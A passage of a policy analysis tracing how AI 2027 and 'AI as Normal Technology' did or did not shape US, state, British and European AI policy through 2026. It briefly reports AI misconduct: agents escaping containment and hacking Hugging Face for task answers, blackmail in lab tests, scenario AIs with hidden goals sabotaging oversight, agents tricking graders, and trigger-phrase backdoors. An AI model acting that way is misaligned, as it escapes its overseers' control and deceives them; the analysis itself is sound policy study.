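By mid-September 2026, Amodei had called for slower AI development and OpenAI's Sam Altman had warned that people could lose control of the future. Trump called the concerns a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*, 2026). Vance accepted that AI carried risks, but told reporters that Americans should not be scared and that AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" looked like a Trojan horse, as Sunil recounts.

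Vance's tone varied with the audience and the week. On 18 September, CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026) paired reports of AI behaving unexpectedly with a warning from Vance about "Frankenstein". Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* covers his interview with a Christian podcaster, in which he said he sensed such energy around some AI companies. It also recalls his advice to Air Force graduates that humans must make decisions over life and death.

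At the end of the month Vance ruled out a film-style version of the takeover that AI 2027 imagines. According to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, he said that machines seizing nuclear weapons and killing people was "just not gonna happen". He called cyber capability the most obvious danger of the leading models so far. He wanted to begin with competition and existing product liability law, and to add rules only if those failed.

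Much of this resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's position, including the suspicion that regulation favours large companies. Vance already held that view in February 2025, two months before their essay appeared, when he advised governments in a Paris speech to ask who benefits when a large company requests safety rules. He also supported much less regulation than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

No White House official appears to have cited "AI as Normal Technology" in public, and the Action Plan does not mention it. This doesn't rule out influence, but there is even less public evidence of it than for AI 2027, where the evidence is a single sentence.

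By December, Vance sounded less optimistic about AI's economic effects than he had in the Rome interview. Speaking at Samford University in Alabama after heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections, he warned that AI could produce extreme inequality, according to RIA Novosti's *Вэнс предупредил, что ИИ может превратить американцев в "наемных рабов"* (2026). ABC News' *Vance tells Republicans to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026) reported that he urged his party to address economic insecurity. He also called political bias in AI models a threat to free speech, according to Zimmermann's *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (2026). These concerns fit the likely harms listed in "AI as Normal Technology" better than they fit AI 2027's plot, but the election explains the new emphasis on inequality more simply.

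It remained unclear how Vance's views would become policy. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) quoted Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School, who believed no country had a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the workforce.

### Whether cyber capabilities explain more than either text

| Official action | Uptake shown | Evidence that would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Vance's interview, May 2025 | Exposure to AI 2027, with an indirect citation | Testimony that the scenario changed his advice to Trump |
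| Action Plan, July 2025 | None for either text | A draft or staff memo that credits one of them |
| Early access to models, June 2026 | None for either text | A rule covering models that companies use only internally |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models, June 2026 | None for either text | An official reason that depends on AI escaping human control |
| Dialogue and summit with China, autumn 2026 | None for either text | An American proposal to verify limits on training |

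AI 2027 does not appear to have changed White House policy. Vance read the scenario, but two months later the administration published a plan to speed up AI, and in August its advisers said the fear of a takeoff was mistaken. The policy changed almost a year after the interview, within weeks of a briefing on models that could break into computer systems. Officials then talked about banks, hospitals and water plants rather than AI that does AI research.

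Sacks had rejected the takeoff argument and distrusted Anthropic, yet he accepted the cyber threat. If a demonstration persuaded him, he did not need to believe the forecast. The influence of AI 2027 on Vance is harder to judge. He had worried about the end of cybersecurity in the same interview in which he mentioned AI 2027, and reading it may have made him quicker to take the Mythos briefing seriously. But he had also heard from AI companies and security officials, and his fear for people's bank accounts is too common to trace to one source.

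Cybersecurity concerns explain the spring calls and the meeting with the banks very well. They explain the June withdrawal and the talks with China less completely. The quarrel with Anthropic may also have contributed to the withdrawal, and rivalry between the United States and China had put AI on the agenda long before Mythos.

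## Congress and the American states

Congress leaves a fuller record than the White House because its committees publish transcripts and witnesses submit written statements. From April 2025 to December 2026, no citation of AI 2027 or "AI as Normal Technology" has surfaced in hearing records, and none of the seven authors appears to have testified. This could change, since some transcripts take many months to come out. Private meetings leave no record, including the one-hour session for senators described in The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Members of Congress did discuss the main ideas of both texts, but they and their witnesses usually got those ideas from company executives or economists.

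### The China committee's hearing

The House Select Committee on China held a hearing on AI on 25 June 2025, twelve weeks after AI 2027 came out. Nobody named either text in the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), but several speakers described a future much like the one in AI 2027. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and announced an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to follow human values and the laws that apply to people. Ritchie Torres predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. Jill Tokuda asked whether a state that lost control of its AI could create an independent actor that every country would have to deal with.

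Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the committee that the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial advantage and one towards superintelligence. In his written statement, Beall (2025) argued that the second race "cannot be won – only survived" and that it might require a treaty. He was more cautious in his spoken testimony, proposing a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent.

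The exchange closest to AI 2027 came near the end of the hearing. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said AI would soon be able to do its own research and development, and asked where the red line was. Beall answered that the danger starts when an AGI-level system can build its successors, and Moran agreed. Jack Clark of Anthropic added that nobody would want an AI that occasionally tries blackmail to design its own successor. This happens in AI 2027, where an AI called Agent-4 corrupts the successor it designs.

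AI 2027 could have reached the hearing through Clark, who had praised it in his newsletter. Another member, Neal Dunn, quoted a recent issue of the newsletter to him. But Clark's blackmail example came from Anthropic's own tests, and his date for powerful AI, late 2026 or early 2027, was the one Anthropic had given the White House in March. Moran used a framing that AI 2027 shares, but the transcript does not show where he found it.

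Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* judged that the lawmakers' awareness would have been "unthinkable just months ago". But the committee also heard from Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst who thought it nearly impossible to predict how AI would develop or how people would adopt it, and who worried more about moving too slowly. Krishnamoorthi had claimed that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, but in April 2026 Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the same committee that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal.

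### Where other witnesses got their forecasts

Nancy Mace opened a hearing in September 2025 by saying that some experts thought AGI was a few years away, while others thought it was decades away, if it was possible at all. She named no one on either side, according to the transcript of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025). Her witness Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, described AIs that help to build their own successors. He cited Clark's June testimony for a date.

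CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* likewise took its short timelines from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A member of Congress could therefore hear the same forecast from several witnesses and mistake it for several independent ones. These executives know their own models well, but they also raise money on the promise of rapid progress.

The case for slow change reached Congress mainly through economists. In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, presented at a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026, Rinehart (2026) pointed out that American factories began switching to electricity in the 1890s but relied more on steam until about 1920. Tractors took two decades to spread from the Wheat Belt to the Corn Belt. He also cited surveys of 25,000 Danish workers, whose chatbots saved them an average of 2.8 per cent of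 their time and had no measurable effect on pay or employment. Narayanan and Kapoor also use the history of electricity to argue that change will be slow, but Rinehart credited the economists who had studied it.

Rinehart advised Congress to prepare for several futures at once. He sketched two, slow diffusion that mostly helps workers and sharp pressure on entry-level jobs, so a committee that prepared only for these would have no plan for a fast takeoff. Muro (2026), also of Brookings, had given a Senate subcommittee an agenda for wider adoption that March. It included more research funding, regional AI clusters, training and support for displaced workers. He quoted Vance on the benefits for workers and did not mention the Knight Institute essay.

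In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the commentator Zvi used the phrase "normal technology" to criticise senators at a May 2025 hearing for treating AI like any other industry. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had once proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI, testified at the hearing that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

### Transparency laws in California and New York

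Two states have passed laws aimed at the companies that build the most powerful models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
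|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Essentially the same companies |
| What they must publish | A plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model | A plan for managing catastrophic risks |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
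| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

Neither law requires a licence or limits how capable a model may be. The New York legislature had voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul's changes removed that ban. The New York law still requires developers to write a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents to the state.

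A legislator can support these duties without believing either account. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that helps criminals shut down a hospital network could cause that much harm even if AI in general spreads slowly. Both sides backed transparency in their joint statement. The duties also help the state learn about accidents, even if both accounts are wrong.

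One part of SB 53 looks more like a response to AI 2027. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Internal use is how Agent-3 stays hidden from the British government in the story, and the federal order of June 2026 on access before release doesn't cover it. But the case for this requirement doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, because a model can do damage before its release without being superintelligent. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment.

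The dates are also inconclusive. Sponsors introduced both bills before April 2025. Wiener added most of SB 53's transparency duties that July, after AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" had appeared, but he drew on advice from an expert group that Newsom had convened the year before.

Industry mainly objects that every state will write its own version. Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, told Mace's subcommittee that state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025 and that complying with this patchwork was "crippling" for a start-up. Wiener answered that SB 53 mostly holds the largest companies to promises they have already made, and the revenue threshold does spare start-ups the main duties. A better criticism is that the laws may be too weak. Companies write their own safety plans, so a vague plan can be legal, and a $1 million fine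 is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company above the threshold.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published by the libertarian magazine Reason in November, the bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes the department as cabinet-level.

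Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence more broadly than the bill's name suggests. The definition includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which is closer to strong AGI than to superintelligence. It also includes AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

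Unlike the transparency laws, the ban makes sense only if superintelligence is near. If it is 30 years away, Congress could wait ten years, learn a great deal and still have 20 left to act, whereas a pause in 2026 would immediately hold back medical, scientific and commercial uses of AI. Outlawing precursors likewise helps only if they would quickly lead to superintelligence. If superintelligence is impossible, the permanent ban does little by itself, but the pause and the precursor rule would hold back useful AI just as much. The sponsors don't have to be certain that superintelligence is close, though, because even a small chance of irreversible harm might persuade a cautious legislator to vote for the ban.

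This is the premise of AI 2027, and the law would be the clearest American example of acting on it. But the sponsors didn't necessarily get the premise from AI 2027. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, an earlier bill by Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt the construction of AI data centres opened by citing warnings from the heads of AI companies and the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as two open letters from the Future of Life Institute. When announcing the ban, Sanders pointed to the Hugging Face attack.

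Reason objects that the ban would cover AI people already use. The ban's wording supports this objection, since existing models match people at a broad range of tasks, including much of mathematics and programming. Casar has argued that such models are already too powerful to control properly and that the industry is less regulated than the average food truck. In November he named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would not cover most current products, but officials would still have to decide when ordinary use of AI in a laboratory becomes self-improvement.

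Supporters of faster development also object that China would carry on, which was Vance's worry about a pause. The sponsors answer in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, that the United States would pursue international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere. But the American pause would begin before any such agreement existed, so Congress would be betting that China could be persuaded later.

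### The report on Chinese open-weight models

The third measure concerns products already in use. In April 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House homeland security and China committees, began investigating American companies that build on Chinese models. Their first letters went to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) also describes their concern about unauthorised *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. By July the inquiry extended to consumer platforms, business software and systems with access to sensitive data, according to the committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

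The chairmen published their report on 20 November. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, summarised it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairmen found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good, and warned that removing them later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

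The main premise is that the Chinese state could exploit the models, which neither account predicts or rules out. The warning about removal also depends on companies finding it slow and expensive to replace technology they have built into their work. Narayanan and Kapoor would recognise that argument, but it does not depend on their essay. AI 2027 says very little about which models companies such as Airbnb use for tasks like bookings.

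One objection to a ban is that a company can run an open-weight model on its own servers without sending data to China, so a ban would raise costs for little gain in security. Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*, which reposts a CNBC report, notes that the investigators themselves were asking whether American models had become too expensive or restricted. The chairmen answered in a letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*, that companies were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state".

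Clark had raised a more specific concern with the China committee. Anthropic's research showed that a developer can train a model to behave normally until a trigger phrase makes it, for example, write insecure code. He estimated that one of his teams would need a month to test a single model for such a trigger. His evidence does not show that any Chinese model contains one, and Anthropic competes with the companies he was describing.

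The recommendation to build up American open models depends more than the others on which account is right. If AI is a normal technology, those models would spread power among more developers and give companies a safer choice. If a fast takeoff is close, publishing powerful American models could give China capabilities that export controls were meant to deny it. Beall warned in 2025 that open releases and chip controls were "working at cross purposes", because Chinese developers could download American weights and run them on the chips they already had. Rinehart added that the controls encourage Chinese companies to release open models, since companies short of advanced chips have good reason to compete on efficiency and wide use.

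### Who should write the rules

Congress can override state law, a power called *preemption*. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Congress still had not passed a federal AI law by September 2026, The Next Web noted.

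People on both sides of this dispute could cite either account. Someone who expects a fast takeoff might want to override state laws so that American companies stay ahead of China, or might defend them because nobody else is watching those companies. Clark took the second view at the June hearing. He called a federal framework ideal but said that, with so little time left, the country should keep the option of acting through the states.

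People who expect slow diffusion can also favor or oppose state regulation. Fabrizio wanted a ten-year pause on enforcing state laws so that businesses could adopt AI more easily, while Narayanan and Kapoor, who also want AI to spread, prefer several regulators to one. At the China committee's hearing, Seth Moulton argued that states could try out rules that Congress would later learn from. He pointed out that Congress was only now recognizing the dangers of social media, 20 years after its invention.

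Partisanship and dislike of particular states matter too. Republicans attacked Europe's AI Act at a House hearing in May 2025 (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on AI Regulation*). That September, a subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee titled a hearing "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?"

Beall and Clark offered a reason for federal rules that applies however fast AI advances. Beall thought lax oversight of nuclear power had led to an accident and then to regulation so heavy that the country lost much of the industry, and both men feared the same for AI. Their argument supports replacing SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a national law that imposes similar duties, but not the 2025 moratorium, which would have suspended the state laws without replacing them.

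## Briefings that set the accounts side by side for officials

Few civil servants will have time to read AI 2027 or "AI as Normal Technology" in full. They are more likely to learn about the ideas from a briefing, whose writers have already decided how many futures to describe and how they differ. Those decisions can change an account considerably, as they did in two sets of scenarios, an American security report and a talk at the World Bank.

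### Five British futures for 2030

The British government has its own AI scenarios for departments to use in planning. The Government Office for Science wrote a first set in 2023 and replaced it on 15 June 2026 with *AI Scenarios 2030*, a joint project with the technology department and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. Staff from 13 departments and agencies contributed to the workshops, and the outside advisers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wants officials to treat the scenarios as a "shared baseline", though they are not a statement of policy.

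In 2023 GO-Science picked five important and uncertain factors, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 possible combinations. The team discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 update adds job displacement as a sixth factor, so that readers don't confuse how widely people use AI with what happens to their jobs. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every factor. The table shows four of the six factors, and a high score for security means people keep AI under control.

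| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Job displacement | Security | Pace of adoption resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Electricity in the early 20th century |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | The internet in the early 21st century |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Smartphones in the 2010s |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Nothing before it |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Nothing before it |

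Even a capability score of 1 means better AI than in 2026. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030, but skilled people are still better at strategy and negotiation. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task from 2029, after automated research sets off rapid self-improvement.

Take-Off has much in common with AI 2027. In both, an American partnership of companies and government races a nationalised Chinese AI industry. The leading AI has picked up hidden goals in training and quietly sabotages work that could limit its freedom. A memo about its behaviour leaks, and people dismiss the warning signs because they fear losing the race.

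GO-Science lists well over a hundred references, but neither AI 2027 nor "AI as Normal Technology" is among them. Two of the 2023 scenarios already dealt with misaligned AI, so that theme can't have come from AI 2027. The update merged those two, made the race central and cut the safety score of the main one from 4 to 1. The leaked memo makes influence from AI 2027 more likely, but leaks are also common in stories about secret projects. Without drafts or testimony, Take-Off is at most a possible case of officials adopting AI 2027's framing.

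The other changes since 2023 point in different directions. GO-Science renamed "AI Disappoints" as Slow Burn because it no longer thought AI likely to disappoint outright. It lowered the capability score of "AI Wild West", now Open Frontier, from 3 to 1, and raised the adoption score of the scenario about mass job losses from 3 to 5. It also added a scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance the risks with more opportunities. GO-Science did not publish the 2023 set until April 2025, the month the two accounts appeared, which matters when judging whether the accounts influenced these changes.

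### Adoption that follows capability

None of GO-Science's five scenarios represents Narayanan and Kapoor's account. They expect AI to keep improving while adoption lags because organisations and laws take time to adjust, which would require a capability score of at least 3 and an adoption score of 1 or 2. Slow Burn compares AI to electricity, as they do, but adoption in that scenario is slow partly because AI progress slows for lack of computing power and good data.

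The gap arises because GO-Science assumes that more capable AI will generally lead to more adoption, as people find more uses for it and trust it more. In a list of limitations, it concedes that adoption could stay low despite high capability if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist. The document therefore includes the central claim of "AI as Normal Technology" only as a caveat.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also left out this possibility, but in a different way. CFG's *The future of AI* sorts five scenarios by whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. The scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings.

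The two axes simplify a longer process. CFG began with 25 possible drivers of AI's future and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI makes the whole research process at least three times faster. Of the 512 possible sets of answers, the team discarded those it found implausible, inconsistent or irrelevant to policy and grouped the rest. It had dropped one driver, "quick AI uptake" (more than a billion weekly users), because it judged that the number of users depends on how capable AI is and how developers compete.

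Plateau is CFG's slowest scenario. Progress is slow because businesses take years to build AI into complicated work, developers have run out of high-quality data, and agents have learned to trick the software that grades them. In one ending, cheap models run on people's own phones and society has time to adapt. In the other, a group strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, and automated attacks overwhelm small companies and local governments. The second ending is a useful warning that slow progress may not be safe.

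If adoption follows capability, a minister who sees AI do well in tests should prepare for large job losses within a few years. If it doesn't, the minister has reason to find out what is stopping hospitals and schools from using the tools well.

The Department of Health and Social Care came close to asking the second question when it adapted the British scenarios. According to a case study in the GO-Science document, the department took advanced AI as given and asked how well the health system would deploy it. But it used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which all assume high adoption (scores of 4 or 5), and set aside the two slower scenarios. Unless its analysts changed those scores, they didn't test their plans against a future in which hospitals have excellent AI but can't make it work.

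### AI 2027's part in the European scenarios

CFG openly drew on the AI 2027 team. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among about 20 experts who commented on the drafts, but Narayanan and Kapoor were not. CFG excluded anyone with direct ties to industry from this group. CFG also took ideas from the scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, and used AI 2027's projections of computing power as an upper limit for each year's largest training run. In AI 2027, the leading company's computing power grows by a factor of 3.4 each year. CFG's starting rates range from a factor of 2.5 in Plateau to 3.5 in Take-off, and fall as electricity and chips run short.

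CFG's use of AI 2027 in a briefing for policymakers is well documented, but it shows what CFG's researchers read rather than what any official did. CFG shared its first draft in September 2024, before the scenario came out, and stopped adding material in April 2025, so the AI 2027 team's ideas reached the project mainly through conversation and early work. "AI as Normal Technology" appeared too late to have much effect on the briefing.

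The British and European scenarios are also not fully independent. Two researchers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, advised both teams, and CFG took the publication of the first British set as support for its own method. An official who finds a takeoff scenario in both should not count it as two independent judgements that a takeoff is plausible.

### Three views and five questions

*Converging Risks*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in May 2026, compares worldviews instead of presenting scenarios and is mainly for people who work on national security. FAS, which researchers from the wartime atomic bomb project founded in 1945, prepared it with the Future of Life Institute through six roundtables, on subjects from nuclear command to biosecurity, and six briefings for policymakers. More than 300 people took part. The named contributors include staff of two federal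 agencies and Mark Beall, who had testified to the House China committee.

FAS divides opinion into three camps:

- **Mirage.** AI is overhyped, and the main dangers are fraud, wasted investment and products that don't work.
- **Normal technology.** AI is powerful but spreads through institutions over decades, and the danger lies in how people use it.
- **Autonomous power.** AI may soon act for itself, and people may lose control of it.

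FAS names both texts in its notes. It quotes "AI as Normal Technology" to define the second camp and cites AI 2027 as an example of the third. It also cites AI 2027 for the fear that time to prepare may already be running out.

According to FAS, the camps differ most over who is acting. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, someone in the mirage camp might ask who sold the hospital such poor security software. Someone in the normal technology camp would look for the criminal who used the agent and ask why nobody had fixed the flaw. Someone in the autonomous power camp would want to know whether the agent had chosen the target itself. FAS lists five further disagreements, including which historical comparisons to trust and what "safety" means. These help explain why experts can seem to contradict each other when they are all right about different things.

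FAS then offers five questions to ask about any proposal. The answers below are illustrations for two invented bills.

| Question | A power to halt training runs | A duty on hospitals to test AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is the relevant actor? | The AI system | The hospital and its staff |
| What evidence and comparisons support it? | Trends in AI's research skills, and arguments about why AI might seek power | Tools that failed in use, and earlier medical devices |
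| Which risk or opportunity is it about? | Loss of human control | Wrong diagnoses and misplaced trust |
| What evidence would count for or against it? | How much research speeds up as AI does more of it | How tools perform on real patients |
| Will that evidence arrive in time? | Perhaps not, if a takeoff lasts only months | Yes, if trials come before wide use |

The last question is the most valuable because it separates disagreement about the facts from disagreement about whether to wait for evidence before acting. Two officials could agree that the pace of automated research will show which account is right. One might still vote now for the power to halt training, because by the time the evidence is clear it could be too late to pass a law.

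The Future of Life Institute also paid for the report and the meetings. The institute has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. FAS cites that statement, AI 2027, and an essay by the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, as sources for the autonomous power view. FAS discloses the funding and says that the views are its authors' own. Its description of the normal technology camp is careful and detailed, and shows little sign of bias.

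If the funding had any effect, it would be easier to miss in what FAS chose to cover. After the first chapter, FAS largely drops the mirage view because it thinks the other two views show global risks more clearly. Its recommendations include restricting broad access to AI capabilities that favour attackers, which Narayanan and Kapoor would call nonproliferation. It also supports resilience, but warns governments not to use it as an excuse for tolerating preventable risks. Many security experts with no connection to the institute would agree with all of this, so the funding is a reason to read the recommendations closely but not to dismiss them.

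### One account without its rival

At the World Bank's development economics conference, Narayanan presented only his own side. One slide advised governments to "Promote diffusion, not innovation". The advice is convenient for the many countries that will never train a leading model, because they can act on it, for example by digitising records and training workers.

Narayanan compared AI to the internet. Most knowledge work now depends on the internet, which would have sounded crazy at the beginning, yet its effect on productivity has been small. It decimated some professions but helped people in the vast majority of jobs, and these changes took a few decades. He also suggested that people who know a profession understand AI's uses there far better than computer scientists or economists do. He warned governments against adopting AI hastily, but also against letting procedure grow until nothing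 gets done.

Superintelligence received much less attention, though Narayanan repeated the essay's warning that defences against it could concentrate power. The slides' conclusion on catastrophic risks in general is "We have work to do but we're on track", but the posted version includes almost no argument for this, so an economist who kept only the slides could not check that reassurance.

### What a box leaves out

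FAS also wrote an eight-page booklet for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, which gives each camp a few lines and cites both texts only as web links in the endnotes. Its description of the normal technology camp omits the four dangers that the full report lists as that camp's worries, including tools that fail outside trials and staff who trust them too much. The booklet suggests that this camp might see AI-assisted cyberattacks as manageable while defences spread over "the next couple of decades", and that the superintelligence camp might want a "revolutionary regulatory approach".

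Those summaries make one side look complacent and the other extreme. But Narayanan and Kapoor want defences in place before an attack, and the measures the AI 2027 team supported in 2025 were mostly about transparency. An official who read only the booklet would probably not guess that the two sides had signed a joint list of policies.

Take-Off also omits AI 2027's second ending, in which a committee vote leads to a slowdown. GO-Science assumes no new action by the British government so that departments can use the scenarios to test their own ideas. That makes sense for the purpose, but it means readers see where the race leads without seeing the decisions that might have stopped it.

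Where a briefing places a scenario also affects how moderate it looks. In the FAS report, normal technology comes between hype and superintelligence and looks like the moderate choice. In the British set, the nearest equivalent is at the slow end, and GO-Science describes it as showing the lowest plausible level of adoption. A cautious official who always picks the middle option would choose normal technology after reading the FAS report, but after reading the British set would choose Augmented Growth, in which AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks by 2030.

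GO-Science and CFG both decline to say how likely their scenarios are. This avoids false precision, but readers may assign their own probabilities without noticing. In three of GO-Science's five scenarios, AI at least matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030, and in one there is a takeoff. A reader who treats the five as equally likely therefore gives these outcomes chances of 60 and 20 per cent, only because of how many scenarios GO-Science wrote. CFG still makes a broad judgement about likelihood, since one of its main conclusions is that "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely".

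Readers could make a similar mistake with the scores. In the main text, GO-Science gives Slow Burn a 3 for access to AI models, but in an annex it gives a 2. The slip is harmless in a workshop discussion, but it could mislead an analyst who copied the figures into a spreadsheet.

### AI 2027 in the House of Lords

On 22 January 2026, the Labour peer Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town referred to "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027" during questions in the House of Lords (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He asked how the government was preparing, and whether the Lords could coordinate its own work better in a year when it had no specialist AI committee.

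The minister's reply described the AI Security Institute's research and its work with other countries, and did not mention the scenario. When another peer asked for a timetable for laws on superintelligence, the minister defended leaving AI to existing regulators, each handling the risks in its own sector. Much of that answer fits Narayanan and Kapoor's views, but the approach had been British policy since 2023, two years before their essay.

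Other peers raised the subject in the same month as Lord Pitkeathley. On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a debate on keeping advanced AI under control, which followed a warning from the head of the security service MI5. Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026) records that he called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and thanked ControlAI, a campaign group, for help with his speech. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, also thanked ControlAI when he asked on 29 January about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI.

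Ministers avoided taking sides on the forecasts. According to Hansard, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told peers that there was "a lot of debate" about the path and pace of AI, and Lord Leong said on 3 February that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. He also stressed how much debate there was.

Lord Pitkeathley's question is a clear case of citation, the second of the four grades of uptake. MI5 and ControlAI had both given peers reasons to raise superintelligence, so the question doesn't show that AI 2027 put it on the Lords' agenda. One question in one chamber also doesn't show how often members of other parliaments have discussed either account.

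## The rival programmes of 2026: a negotiated slowdown or investment in resilience

For fifteen months after AI 2027 came out, officials who accepted its premises had only a few modest recommendations to act on. On 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a full programme, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Two months earlier, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan had argued for spending on resilience rather than drastic intervention. Some measures in the two programmes are compatible, but a government would have to choose between them on open-weight models and on a slowdown.

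### A deal to delay superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, written by a team of six led by Thomas Larsen, calls its Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It is another story with specific dates, but this time the American government follows the authors' advice, and they try to predict how everyone else would respond. They believe most AI policies look much weaker once someone writes out in detail how they would succeed, and they wanted to test their own that way.

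In the story, companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030, but in 2029 the United States and China agree to prevent it. Development stops for about six months while inspectors set up their equipment. It then resumes under a limit on AI's abilities that both countries raise together. By about 2035 AI matches the best human professionals in nearly every field. The governments hold it near that level while researchers, with AI's help, work out how to make superintelligence safe. They finish in 2040, but the plan allows the pause to last as long as necessary.

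The deal also requires AI companies to publish "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look* (2026). Dozens of companies in many countries could then catch up, so no single company or president would control the only advanced AI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours he was frustrated that people thought the deal would create a global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would see what it allowed.

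The slowdown in Plan A is slow only compared with the authors' forecast. In the story, governments have to limit economic growth to one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work, while the others live on a public dividend. Even this cautious path brings change far faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Plan A is compared with four alternatives. Plan D is to race, Plan C is to spend a few months of the American lead on safety, and Plan B is to do the same while holding China back, by sabotage if necessary. Plan S is to shut down AI development. Kokotajlo prefers Plan A to Plan S mainly because he expects any shutdown to collapse eventually, after which companies would resume at full speed. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), comes closer to Plan S. It would cap the computing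 power that companies may use for training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, while leaving people free to use existing AI.

### How each country would check the other

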